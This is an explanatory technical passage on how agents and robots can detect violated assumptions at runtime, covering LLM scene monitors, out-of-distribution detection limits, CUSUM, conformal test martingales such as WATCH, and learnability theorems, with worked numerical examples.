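Some failures involve familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. In an example from *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a car's perception system reports a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The lights are real, but they are unlit and being transported for installation. A detector that examined each light separately might find nothing unusual. The paper's monitor converts the car's observations into a written description at regular intervals and has an LLM judge whether anything in the scene is odd.

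The LLM supplies general knowledge that nobody had to write down for this particular car, such as that traffic lights on the back of a truck don't control traffic. This is close to what McCarthy's block-moving program lacked. An LLM that read "the first block is glued to the table" could conclude that moving it will fail, without any axiom about glue. But it can only do this if the perception system recognises the glue and includes it in the description.

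A language-model monitor also needs to know what the robot is doing. The monitor in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) receives a description of the robot, its current task, a list of observed objects and an explanation of the monitor's role. In early experiments, asking whether an object was anomalous without this context failed to capture how the object related to the robot and its surroundings. A ladder is ordinary on a building site, but it matters if it is on the pad where a drone is about to land. Engineers therefore still have to describe the robot's task, even though they don't have to list the assumptions it depends on.

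Later work applies similar monitors to robots that learn their behaviour from demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes tests on a robot that closes the lids of a box. The robot succeeded 91% of the time with boxes of the usual size and 41% of the time with rescaled boxes. One of the detectors compared, which used the robot's own image encoder, flagged every run with the rescaled boxes, including the successful ones. It detected that the boxes were unusual but did not distinguish the runs that would fail from those that would succeed.

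The same tests included three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Given only a single image, none of them classified more than 7% of the successful runs as successes. The vision-language monitor could also use the elapsed time. It correctly reported a failure once the time limit had passed with the lids still open, but that was too late to help. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may interpret the images better, though a single image still can't show whether a robot is making progress.

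*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) monitors a robot using the internal activations of its controller, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Small programs called probes estimate from these activations how far the task has advanced, and the monitor raises an alarm when progress departs from what is expected. SAFE, an earlier method, trains a classifier to predict success or failure from the activations. The new monitor requires only successful demonstrations and runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external foundation-model monitor. The team reports that its failure detection is competitive with or better than SAFE's.

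Training a monitor only on successful runs helps it detect violations of unwritten assumptions, because nobody has to imagine the failure beforehand. A jammed hinge, a slippery lid and a stray cable would all slow the robot down, which the monitor could flag. It still depends on a stated definition of progress, so it would probably miss a failure that leaves progress intact, such as the robot smoothly packing and closing the wrong customer's box.

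### When every input looks normal

Some assumptions can fail without making any input unusual. Suppose an agent handles refund requests, and the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 without updating the agent. Customers keep sending the same kinds of requests, but some of the answers that were right last week are now wrong. With x for the request and y for the correct answer, the joint distribution is

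p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Only the second factor has changed, so any score that a detector computes from the request alone has the same distribution as before and crosses the threshold just as often. The detector's power equals its false alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. A better network, a larger training set, or an LLM that reads only the requests would do no better. Impossibility theorems extend the point to changes that do affect the inputs.

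The fuel sensor that always reads 10 litres too high is a similar case, since a working sensor could have produced every reading. Other examples are a currency tool that keeps returning yesterday's exchange rate and a user who asks for captions without mentioning which device is playing the film. To catch these failures, the agent needs information besides the input, such as a second sensor's reading, the date on the exchange rate or an answer from the user, and someone has to think of obtaining it beforehand.

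In other cases the evidence appears only across many inputs. Suppose a network is right on 99% of daytime pictures and 80% of night pictures, and a tenth of its training pictures were taken at night. Its error rate on that mix is 2.9%. If the agent moves to a shift on which 60% of pictures are taken at night, the error rate rises to 12.4%, although each picture resembles many in the training data. Guérin and colleagues suggest that it may be clearer to apply the term OOD to a set of inputs on which accuracy falls below a chosen limit than to a single input. A detector can catch the change of shift by counting night pictures over a few hours, but not by checking each picture separately.

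## How does an agent tell a lasting change from a chance oddity?

Counting night pictures over a few hours means checking the count repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. If a monitor checks an assumption ten times a second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises an average of 36 false alarms an hour while nothing is wrong. Adding monitors also produces more false alarms. If an agent runs fifty independent monitors, each with a false alarm rate of 1% per mission, the chance of no false alarms in a mission is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so about 39% of missions will have at least one.

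An engineer could make each check stricter. To keep the total risk of a false alarm to 1% an hour, each of the 36,000 checks would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 3.6 million. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the monitor would then raise an alarm only when a reading was at least about five standard deviations from the average, and it would probably miss a moderate change for a long time.

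Repeatedly running a standard significance test can lead an agent to mistake chance variation for a lasting change. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests ways to detect changes in an LLM that grades another system's answers. The usual practice, repeating a standard test on the most recent data, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed for repeated checking, which accumulates evidence over time instead of judging each reading afresh, did so on 3%.

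### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Many agents plan with a model that predicts what each action will do, so they already produce useful evidence. Prediction-error monitoring compares each prediction with the outcome. Suppose an autopilot rows the boat and its model predicts that every stroke will move it 200 centimetres. If a stroke moves it only 190, the error is a shortfall of 10 centimetres. The monitor can detect a leak, weed on the rudder or a headwind without a list of possible problems, because each would cause a shortfall. But it can't distinguish between them, and it will miss a cracked rowlock that hasn't yet slowed the boat.

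A model's errors can also cancel out. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. Its model predicts that 75% of moves in either direction will succeed, but a wind blows to the right, so 95% of moves to the right succeed and only 55% of moves to the left. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, 75% of its moves succeed overall, as predicted. A monitor can detect the wind if it records the direction of each move as well as how probable the model considered the outcome, but not if it records the probability alone.

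### Adding up small errors

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that adds errors up, now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It keeps a single number S and updates it after each observation:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest error, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted at each step. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. While the model is right, the errors average zero and the allowance keeps pulling S back down. If the errors start to average more than k, S tends to climb. S stops at zero because a long run of good strokes could otherwise push it far below zero and hide a later problem.

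Suppose the shortfall normally has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, k is 0.5 and h is 4. The hull starts to leak after the fifth stroke.

| Stroke | Error x | Sum S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.1 (alarm) |

The largest error came at stroke 3, before the leak. A monitor that raised an alarm for any single error above 2 would have given a false alarm then and missed the leak. CUSUM detected the leak with a delay of five strokes.

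Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. Engineers often measure false alarms by the average run length, the average time until the first alarm when nothing is wrong. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives an average run length of about 340 strokes for h = 4 and 940 for h = 5. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises only from about 8 strokes to 10. The extra delay is worth accepting because the run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

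Even with a long average run length, a false alarm will eventually occur. At ten checks a second, an average run length of 20,000 checks gives a false alarm after about 33 minutes on average. Setting the threshold also requires knowing how the errors behave when nothing is wrong, and engineers often don't know this.

### Betting against the assumption

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, don't require knowing that distribution. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. They test exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally probable, as in a shuffled deck of cards. If the assumption holds, a new error is equally likely to take any rank among the errors so far. If the hull starts to leak, later errors will tend to be larger.

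The monitor converts the rank of each new error into a number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value:

p = (number of larger errors + u × number of equal errors) / number of errors

The counts include the new error itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each p-value, chooses a bet that multiplies the wealth by

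1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Choosing ε = −1 means betting on small p-values, which correspond to large errors. Choosing ε = 1 means betting on large p-values, and ε = 0 means not betting. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair.

Suppose the first nine shortfalls are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 centimetres, and the bettor then chooses ε = −1 every time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let u always be 0.5.

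| New error (cm) | Larger errors | p | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 of 10 | 0.050 | 1.450 | 1.45 |
| 8.5 | 2 of 11 | 0.227 | 1.273 | 1.85 |
| 15 | 0 of 12 | 0.042 | 1.458 | 2.69 |
| 2.5 | 10 of 13 | 0.808 | 0.692 | 1.86 |
| 13 | 1 of 14 | 0.107 | 1.393 | 2.60 |

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor who starts with 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. Because every bet is fair, the average final wealth over many repetitions can't exceed 1. If more than 1% of the repetitions reached 100, they alone would push the average above 1. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of sounding falsely during the entire run, however long it lasts and however often the monitor checks. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

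A wealth of 2.60 is thus very weak evidence. This bet can never multiply wealth by more than 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 observations. A bolder bet can get there faster. One example is the power martingale, included in the software package that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents, which multiplies wealth by εp^(ε−1). With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, but a p-value near 1 halves it.

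If each of the fifty monitors must reach 5,000 instead of 100 before raising an alarm, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 50/5,000, or 1%. With a multiplier of 1.4 at every step, reaching the higher threshold takes 26 observations instead of 14.

### Separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

A test of exchangeability can raise an alarm over harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs have changed, but the training data cover young adults well and their risk is easier to predict. The model would do worse if patients were much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children.

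WATCH runs two martingales. The first tracks only the inputs. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale tracks the model's prediction errors and weights old errors by these estimates. If young adults are now twice as common, an old error on a young adult counts twice. When this reweighting accounts for the change, the p-values are evenly spread again and the main martingale is not expected to grow.

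| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | No alarm | Harmless change in the inputs |
| Grows | Alarm | Inputs too different to adapt to |
| Stays low | Alarm | Same inputs, but different correct answers |

The last row would cover the shop that shortened its return period.

In a test on medical spending survey data, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 test cases, without harming the model's predictions. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In another test, some of the pictures given to an image classifier were brightened. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, while WATCH did so only at the most severe, when 30% of the pictures were still unaltered.

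The team also measured the detection delay when the correct answers themselves changed. They compared WATCH with a method from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which directly tests whether the model's average loss has risen. The table gives the average delay over 200 runs, measured in observations, with each test's false alarm rate limited to 1% for the whole run.

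| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Loss tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting thus made almost no difference to detection speed but reduced unnecessary alarms. WATCH's advantage over loss tracking also depends on the false alarm guarantee. When the team required only an average run length of 20,000, WATCH's delays were 102, 156 and 143, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for loss tracking. *What Changed?* (2026) re-implemented WATCH and found delays of 34 to 51 observations on a benchmark with strong changes, much shorter than those of monitors that process data in blocks.

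These delays are counted in observations, so a delay of 116 takes 12 seconds at ten observations a second but almost four months at one patient a day. WATCH's main martingale also needs the correct answer for every case, which may arrive late or never. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that replaces missing answers with a trained estimate of the model's error. That can help when the inputs change, but it can't reveal the shop's new return period.

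The theory behind WATCH originally relied on an unstated assumption. In earlier versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that the weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are correct, but a counterexample with only three observations shows this is false. They found the gap after using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The corrected theorem also requires that each observation not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on the values themselves. Prinster and colleagues say that their practical claims and experiments are unaffected, because the case that WATCH tests meets this condition.

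### A change after a long quiet period

A fair bettor who keeps betting when nothing is wrong usually loses money. With ε = −1 and evenly spread p-values, wealth typically shrinks by about 4.4% per step, although its average stays at 1. If a change comes after 1,000 quiet steps and then multiplies wealth by 1.4 per step, the bettor needs about 134 steps to get back to 1.

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), the bettor divides the starting wealth among all possible starting times. Each share stays in cash until its turn, so the share first bet just after the change has lost nothing. That share is small, but in the same example making up for its size takes only about 33 extra steps. This delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period instead of in proportion to it. Liu and colleagues prove that a logarithmic delay is unavoidable for any test that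 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one designed with exact knowledge of what the change will look like.

If the bettor instead received a new unit of wealth at every possible starting time, the test would control only the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) builds both kinds of test from the same martingales by changing the weights on the starting times.

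The new test also compares each observation with a fixed set of earlier data. In the worked example, the error of 13 had a p-value of 0.107 because the 15 had already been added to the comparison group. Against the original nine errors, its p-value would have been 0.05. As more errors from the leaking boat are added to the group, such errors look more normal and the evidence weakens.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the confidence of an image classifier, with up to 8,000 clean photographs before the corrupted ones began. With 8,000 clean photographs and a fixed comparison set of 1,000, the median detection delay was 51 photographs. An earlier martingale that also used a fixed comparison set took 245.

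### When the order matters anyway

Many traces are not exchangeable even when nothing is wrong. A battery's voltage falls during a flight, and one gust of wind can cause several large errors in a row. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can affect a conformal martingale. In its simulation, a model made a new forecast at every step, each covering the next 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. The underlying process never changed. With independent targets, the martingale reached its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with the limit of 5%. With overlapping targets, it did so in 58 or 59. Ville's inequality guarantees the 5% limit only when the game is fair, and the overlap made it unfair.

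In the simulation with a fixed scoring rule, using only forecasts that started 96 steps apart restored the guarantee. But this discards most of the data, so an alarm may take much longer.

Kurečka and colleagues avoid assuming exchangeability by betting against the agent's model. For the agent on the windy line, the model allows the chance of success to be anywhere from 65% to 85%. Suppose a bet multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a successful move to the right and by 0.4 after a slip. Under the model, wealth is not expected to grow, because even at 85% the average multiplier is 0.995. With the wind, 95% of these moves succeed, and wealth reaches 20 after about 67 of them. Because the limit on expected growth holds for each bet given everything that has happened so far, the steps may depend on each other in any way the model allows. The method requires the agent to have a model that predicts probabilities.

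For an LLM agent, the model can be statistical. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which scores a run after each step and compares how probable the scores so far would be in failed and successful runs. The ratio of these two probabilities is the bettor's wealth. Estimating the ratio requires examples of failed runs, so E-valuator may be slow to detect an unfamiliar kind of failure.

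### Learning what to bet on

Most of these monitors track one number chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bettor revise that choice as data arrive. In one version, an LLM reads the observations so far and proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers may have changed. The bettor chooses each bet using only past data, which keeps the game approximately fair. The guarantee covers the average run length and is exact only in the limit of a large comparison set, although 30 examples were enough in the paper's tests.

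When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the LLM found the right question and detected the change faster than monitors with fixed scores. One of those monitors had a score based on texts about ambiance, but it was still slow because those texts represented the change poorly.

The team also examined clinical notes that an AI system drafted at a hospital, before and after a known update. Their adaptive monitors again detected the change faster. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes, so a correct alarm here would have flagged an improvement.

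### Slow drift and brief failures

A slow change may stay within a monitor's allowance for a long time. Suppose the rower's average error grows by 0.001 standard deviations per stroke. Ignoring random variation, it takes 500 strokes to exceed CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, and about 90 more for the sum to reach 4. A smaller allowance would help, but would cause more false alarms unless the threshold rose. The test by Liu and colleagues can also miss small drifts, because it allows for error in its reference set. With 1,000 reference observations and 95% confidence, their simplest formula gives a margin of about 0.043. If a drift moves the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.47 and then stops, the shift is smaller than this margin, so no constant bet can be expected to grow.

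An agent that keeps learning can adapt to a lasting change, after which its errors no longer show that anything changed. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, their adaptive forecaster's errors returned to normal within 96 steps, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. Running a frozen copy alongside the learning model therefore preserves evidence of the change.

Brief failures raise the opposite problem. With the CUSUM settings above, an error of two standard deviations adds 1.5 to the sum at each stroke. If the sum starts at zero, the error sets off the alarm when it lasts three strokes but not two. The simple conformal bet, which needs at least 12 observations, would miss the error in both cases. Average delay is a poor measure here because it gives little indication of how often the alarm comes in time. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance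 and Disappearance Points* (2021) instead maximises the probability of an alarm within a given window. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), which applies this approach to satellite navigation, counts any alarm after the change has ended as a missed detection.

How long an agent has to detect a failure depends on the consequences, which may outlast the failure itself. The search drone can still go back and retake a bad photo if the alarm comes ten minutes later. But if a payment tool briefly returns the wrong account number, an alarm after the transfer may come too late to stop the payment. When a single bad reading can do that much harm, the agent has to check each reading before acting on it.

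## Does detection require knowing which assumptions to watch?

OOD detectors, CUSUM and conformal martingales need no list of possible failures, but someone has to choose what each of them computes, such as a distance between features, a sum of errors or a rank. A short argument suggests that every such choice leaves the detector blind to something:

1. A detector turns whatever it observes into one of two outputs, alarm or no alarm.
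2. For any such rule, some departures from the assumed world leave the output unchanged, so that the alarm sounds exactly as often as when nothing is wrong.
3. Anyone who guarantees detection therefore needs grounds for thinking that the harmful departures are not among these.

The first step is almost a definition, and it applies to detectors that include a memory, a camera or an LLM. Most of the dispute is about the second step. The third step doesn't specify where the grounds come from, and a list of assumptions is only one possible source.

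### One hundred coin flips

Suppose a casino runs a game on the assumption that its coin is fair, and the coin then alternates between heads and tails for 100 flips. Nobody watching would still believe the coin is fair, but a detector that flags improbable sequences would not flag this one, because a fair coin gives every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰.

Counting switches between heads and tails exposes the alternating coin. With 99 places where a switch can occur, a fair coin switches 49.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating coin switches all 99 times, about ten standard deviations too many. But somebody has to think of counting switches. A coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails switches 49 times, about as often as a fair coin. To catch it, somebody has to think of comparing each flip with the flip two places earlier.

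A file compressor would find both patterns in a long enough run, because it looks for repetition in general. It would miss a coin that follows the binary digits of π, which are completely predictable but don't repeat. No detector can do well against every rigged coin. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the alarm sounds on 1% of all possible sequences. If there were one rigged coin for each sequence, and each coin always produced its sequence, the detector would catch only 1% of the coins. Redesigning the detector with the same false alarm rate would change which coins it catches, but not how many.

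Fortunately, almost all of these coins reproduce a particular irregular sequence of heads and tails, and it is hard to imagine a fault that would cause that. A fault that makes a coin alternate is much more plausible. The casino's confidence in counting switches depends on this judgement about coins, which it can't derive from the probabilities under a fair coin.

One proposed repair is to flag inputs whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, examine this repair using a coin that is supposed to land heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, so a test that flags only low probabilities would accept it, while the repaired test rejects it. But a sequence's probability depends only on how many heads it contains, so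 the repaired test amounts to counting heads. It accepts 75 heads followed by 25 tails, and with a fair coin it accepts every sequence, because all sequences of 100 flips are then equally probable.

### Departures that leave the score unchanged

Zhang and colleagues prove that every test statistic has gaps of this kind. Let P be the distribution of inputs while the assumption holds, and let φ(x) be the test statistic, which may use complete knowledge of P. Their Proposition 1 states that there is another distribution Q under which φ(x) has the same distribution as under P. At any threshold, the alarm therefore sounds equally often under P and Q, so the detector's power against Q equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

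The theorem has one condition, which is that different inputs share a score. More exactly, there must be a set of scores with positive probability for which knowing the score still leaves the input uncertain. The proof then keeps the distribution of scores fixed and moves probability around among inputs with the same score. For each score s in the set, choose a group A that contains some but not all of the probability at that score, pick a number λ between 0 and 1, and define

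q(x | s) = λ p(x | s) / C for x in A, and p(x | s) / C otherwise

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q now gives the inputs in A less probability than P does, so the two distributions differ, but every score is as common as it was.

Two flips of a fair coin illustrate this. Let the score be the number of heads. Heads-tails and tails-heads both score 1, and each has a probability of 25%. If A contains only heads-tails and λ = 1/3, the probability of heads-tails falls to 12.5% and that of tails-heads rises to 37.5%. The number of heads is still 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so a detector that counts heads can't detect the change.

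Giving every input its own score avoids losing information in the score, but it does not remove the limit, because the alarm itself can be treated as the test statistic. The alarm has only two values, and a great many inputs share the value "no alarm", so the condition still holds. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which restates the theorem, characterises shifts with several statistics instead of one. Additional statistics make some hidden departures visible, but others remain hidden as long as the statistics feed a single yes-or-no alarm.

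The hidden departures can be ordinary. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the score is the joint density of two independent, normally distributed measurements. Suppose the measurements are how early or late two suppliers deliver, compared with their forecasts. A shop's agent orders from both, assuming that their delays are unrelated and that both will therefore be late only a quarter of the time. Then the suppliers start using the same carrier, and they are now either both early or both late, though the sizes of their deviations don't change. The density depends only on those sizes and not on the signs, so the distribution of scores stays the same. Both suppliers are now late half the time, and the agent could collect scores for a year without finding out. Counting how often the signs agree would reveal the change within about ten deliveries, since the chance of ten agreements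 in a row is 1 in 1,024 when the delays are unrelated.

The theorem shows that for every detector, some departures stay hidden, but not that these departures are probable or harmful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which departures a detector should catch before calling one detector better than another, because a statistic that gains power against some departures loses power against others.

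### The choice of coordinates

A density score also depends on which quantity is used to represent the input. Suppose a 100-metre river crossing takes between 50 and 200 seconds, with all times equally probable. A monitor that records the time gives every crossing the same density, so it scores none as more unusual than another. A second monitor records the average speed, which carries the same information. On the speed scale, the slow crossings lie close together and the fast ones are spread out, so the density at 0.5 metres per second is 16 times the density at 2 metres per second, and this monitor scores the fastest crossings as the most unusual.

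Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine how far this can go. When an invertible function f changes the coordinates of a single variable, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

An invertible change of coordinates f lowers the density where it stretches the scale and raises it where it compresses the scale. Suppose the original density is positive everywhere on a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then, for any continuous score that stays above a fixed positive number, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates provably turns the density into that score. Choosing the coordinates can therefore produce practically any ranking of inputs from normal to strange. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly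 while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

How a camera encodes colour is a design choice, and it can unintentionally change what a density model flags as anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh generate an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black spread evenly over a wide range of colour values. Going by the densities they state, about one pixel in 1,000 is white. Pixels of one particular dark grey are rarer still. A person would pick out the white specks as the odd ones. But the white pixels occupy such a tiny range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones, so a perfect density model flags only the dark grey, which a person would hardly notice.

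A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both densities and cancels, but it again requires guessing what failures look like. Relabelling text or other discrete inputs doesn't change their probabilities, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same. Detection depended on a similar choice in the image experiment, where the features most useful for detecting one kind of outlier made detection of other kinds worse.

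### If failures never look normal

The hidden distributions in Zhang's proof consist of inputs that also occur when nothing is wrong. If a failure instead always produces inputs that could never occur otherwise, the normal and failure distributions have disjoint supports. A perfect density model then detects every failure, because it gives the failure inputs a density of zero and every normal input a positive density. The engineer doesn't need to know anything else about the failure inputs.

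Zhang and colleagues think that the supports do not overlap in the standard image tests. They argue that one would never draw a photograph of a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles. They therefore blame detection failures on badly estimated densities, though they admit that nobody can test the assumption that the supports are separate. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in either collection makes every picture possible in both. Whether the supports overlap probably depends on the application. They certainly overlap for the coin, because a fair coin can produce any sequence. They also overlap for a shop whose return period has changed, because it receives the same requests as before.

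Even with disjoint supports, the density model has to be extremely accurate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally probable normal inputs and 10,000 strange ones that never occur. Suppose a model mistakenly gives 1% of the total probability to the strange inputs, spread evenly. Each strange input then has a slightly higher probability than any normal one, so the detector ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The mistake barely shows on normal data, where the average log-probability falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

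Something similar happened in one of their experiments, where a generative model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits. Its AUC for telling the two apart was 0.097, far worse than guessing. When the team also trained it to give digits low densities, the AUC rose to 1.000, and it still fit the clothing almost as well. The model was therefore capable of telling the two apart, but the team had to show it the digits first. An engineer can't do that with a failure nobody has thought of.

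### What normal data can teach

Real detectors learn from a limited number of normal inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when that is enough. Their theory defines a situation as a distribution of normal inputs paired with a distribution of inputs after a failure. Detection is learnable for a family of situations if a single algorithm, trained only on normal inputs, converges to the performance of the best available detector in each situation as the training data grow.

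If the family contains all possible situations, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where there is no real choice between detectors. The obstacle is overlap, meaning that the same observation can occur whether or not the assumption holds. Suppose the boat's floor is wet after 10% of crossings with a sound hull and after every crossing with a leak. If the hull leaks on 1% of crossings, an alarm that goes off whenever the floor is wet is wrong on about 10% of crossings, while an agent that ignores the water is wrong on 1%. If the hull leaks on half of crossings, the alarm is wrong on 5% and ignoring the water is wrong on 50%. The best rule depends on how common leaks are, which can't be learned from records of sound crossings.

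Fang and colleagues then restrict the family to situations with disjoint supports. Under mild conditions, detection is still not learnable for any class of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. Neural networks normally have a finite VC dimension, which makes learning possible in ordinary classification. In an earlier version of the work, they conjectured that detection would become learnable if the class also contained a perfect detector for every situation.

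Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this and showed that removing every limit on the class of detectors doesn't help either. Suppose a working sensor returns values between 0 and 1, and a broken one gets stuck at a single value that a working sensor never returns. After any finite number of working readings, infinitely many values have not appeared, and any of them could be the stuck one. A detector that flags all unseen values will flag most new readings from a working sensor, while one that accepts them may miss the fault. If half of the inputs come from failures, no learning rule can keep its expected error below 25% in every situation where normal and failure inputs have disjoint supports.

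Detection becomes possible when the engineer knows something more. The table lists three such cases from Garov and Chaudhuri, all of which also require disjoint supports.

| What the engineer knows | What the detector accepts | Can the engineer fix the amount of data in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Failures differ from every normal input by more than a distance τ | Everything within τ of a training example | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
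| The density of normal inputs, or of failures, changes no faster than a known rate | Regions where normal inputs are dense, or small neighbourhoods of training examples | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Normal inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Everything that lies between training examples | No, not even then |

Suppose a battery has worked at 10, 12 and 15 degrees, and failures lie more than 2 degrees from any temperature at which it works. The detector accepts everything from 8 to 17 degrees and raises an alarm at 20. The alarm may be false, but more data will make false alarms rarer, and the detector never accepts a failure. That guarantee depends on the 2-degree gap, which no amount of data from a working battery can establish, because the gap is partly a fact about failures. The convex case also depends on outside knowledge. An engine may run smoothly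 at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute but shake itself apart at 2,000, and a detector that accepts everything in between would accept that speed.

Fang and colleagues also consider a case where only finitely many distributions of normal data are possible and all inputs lie in a bounded region. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single detector can perform nearly as well as possible both on normal inputs and on every kind of failure that might accompany them. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work in every case.

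These theorems describe the worst case within a family, so they don't predict how often a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data happen to have convenient properties. That may well be true, but an engineer who relies on such a property is making another background assumption.

An agent could also keep learning what is normal after deployment. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this when nobody labels the new data. Suppose a shop starts to receive more large refund requests. Customers could be buying more expensive goods, or fraudsters could have learned to imitate the larger genuine requests. If the requests are the same in both cases, no procedure that sees only the requests can tell them apart. The detector will accept the fraud if it adapts and raise false alarms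 about honest customers if it doesn't. The paper's procedure controls the false alarm rate but has less power to detect real anomalies.

### Do more observations help?

Zhang's theorem concerns decisions about one input at a time, and a detector that collects many inputs can sometimes do much better. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of observations below each value with the share expected under the assumed distribution. If the observations are independent and come from a continuous distribution, the test will eventually detect any fixed change in that distribution, whatever its shape. This property, called consistency, seems to refute the argument's second step.

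Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, explains why it offers less protection than it appears to. A distribution can depart from the assumed one in infinitely many unrelated directions. It can shift, widen, develop two humps, and so on. Let α be the false alarm rate and K the size of a departure, scaled so that the same K is equally hard to detect at any sample size. For each direction, take the largest difference between the test's power and α for departures up to that size. Janssen proves that the squares of these differences, added over all the directions, come to at most

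α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

With a false alarm rate of 5% and K = 2, a one-sided test designed for a single known departure detects it about 64% of the time. The formula gives 2.55, so no test can have a power of 55% or more in over ten unrelated directions, or 15% or more in over 254. In the infinitely many others, its power is close to 5%. With four times as many observations, a test could detect departures half as large, but the same limit applies at that size. A consistent test will eventually detect every fixed departure, but it may need far more observations than the agent can collect before the harm is done.

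Choosing a test therefore means choosing which departures to detect early, even if the engineer doesn't realise it. Janssen notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to shifts in the median, and he advises statisticians to find out which departures the tests in their software detect best. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) examines another common default, Pearson's chi-squared test. In three examples with parameters fitted to the data, its power against certain departures was about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Sequential tests involve a similar choice, since a bettor who stakes everything on larger errors loses money when the errors shrink.

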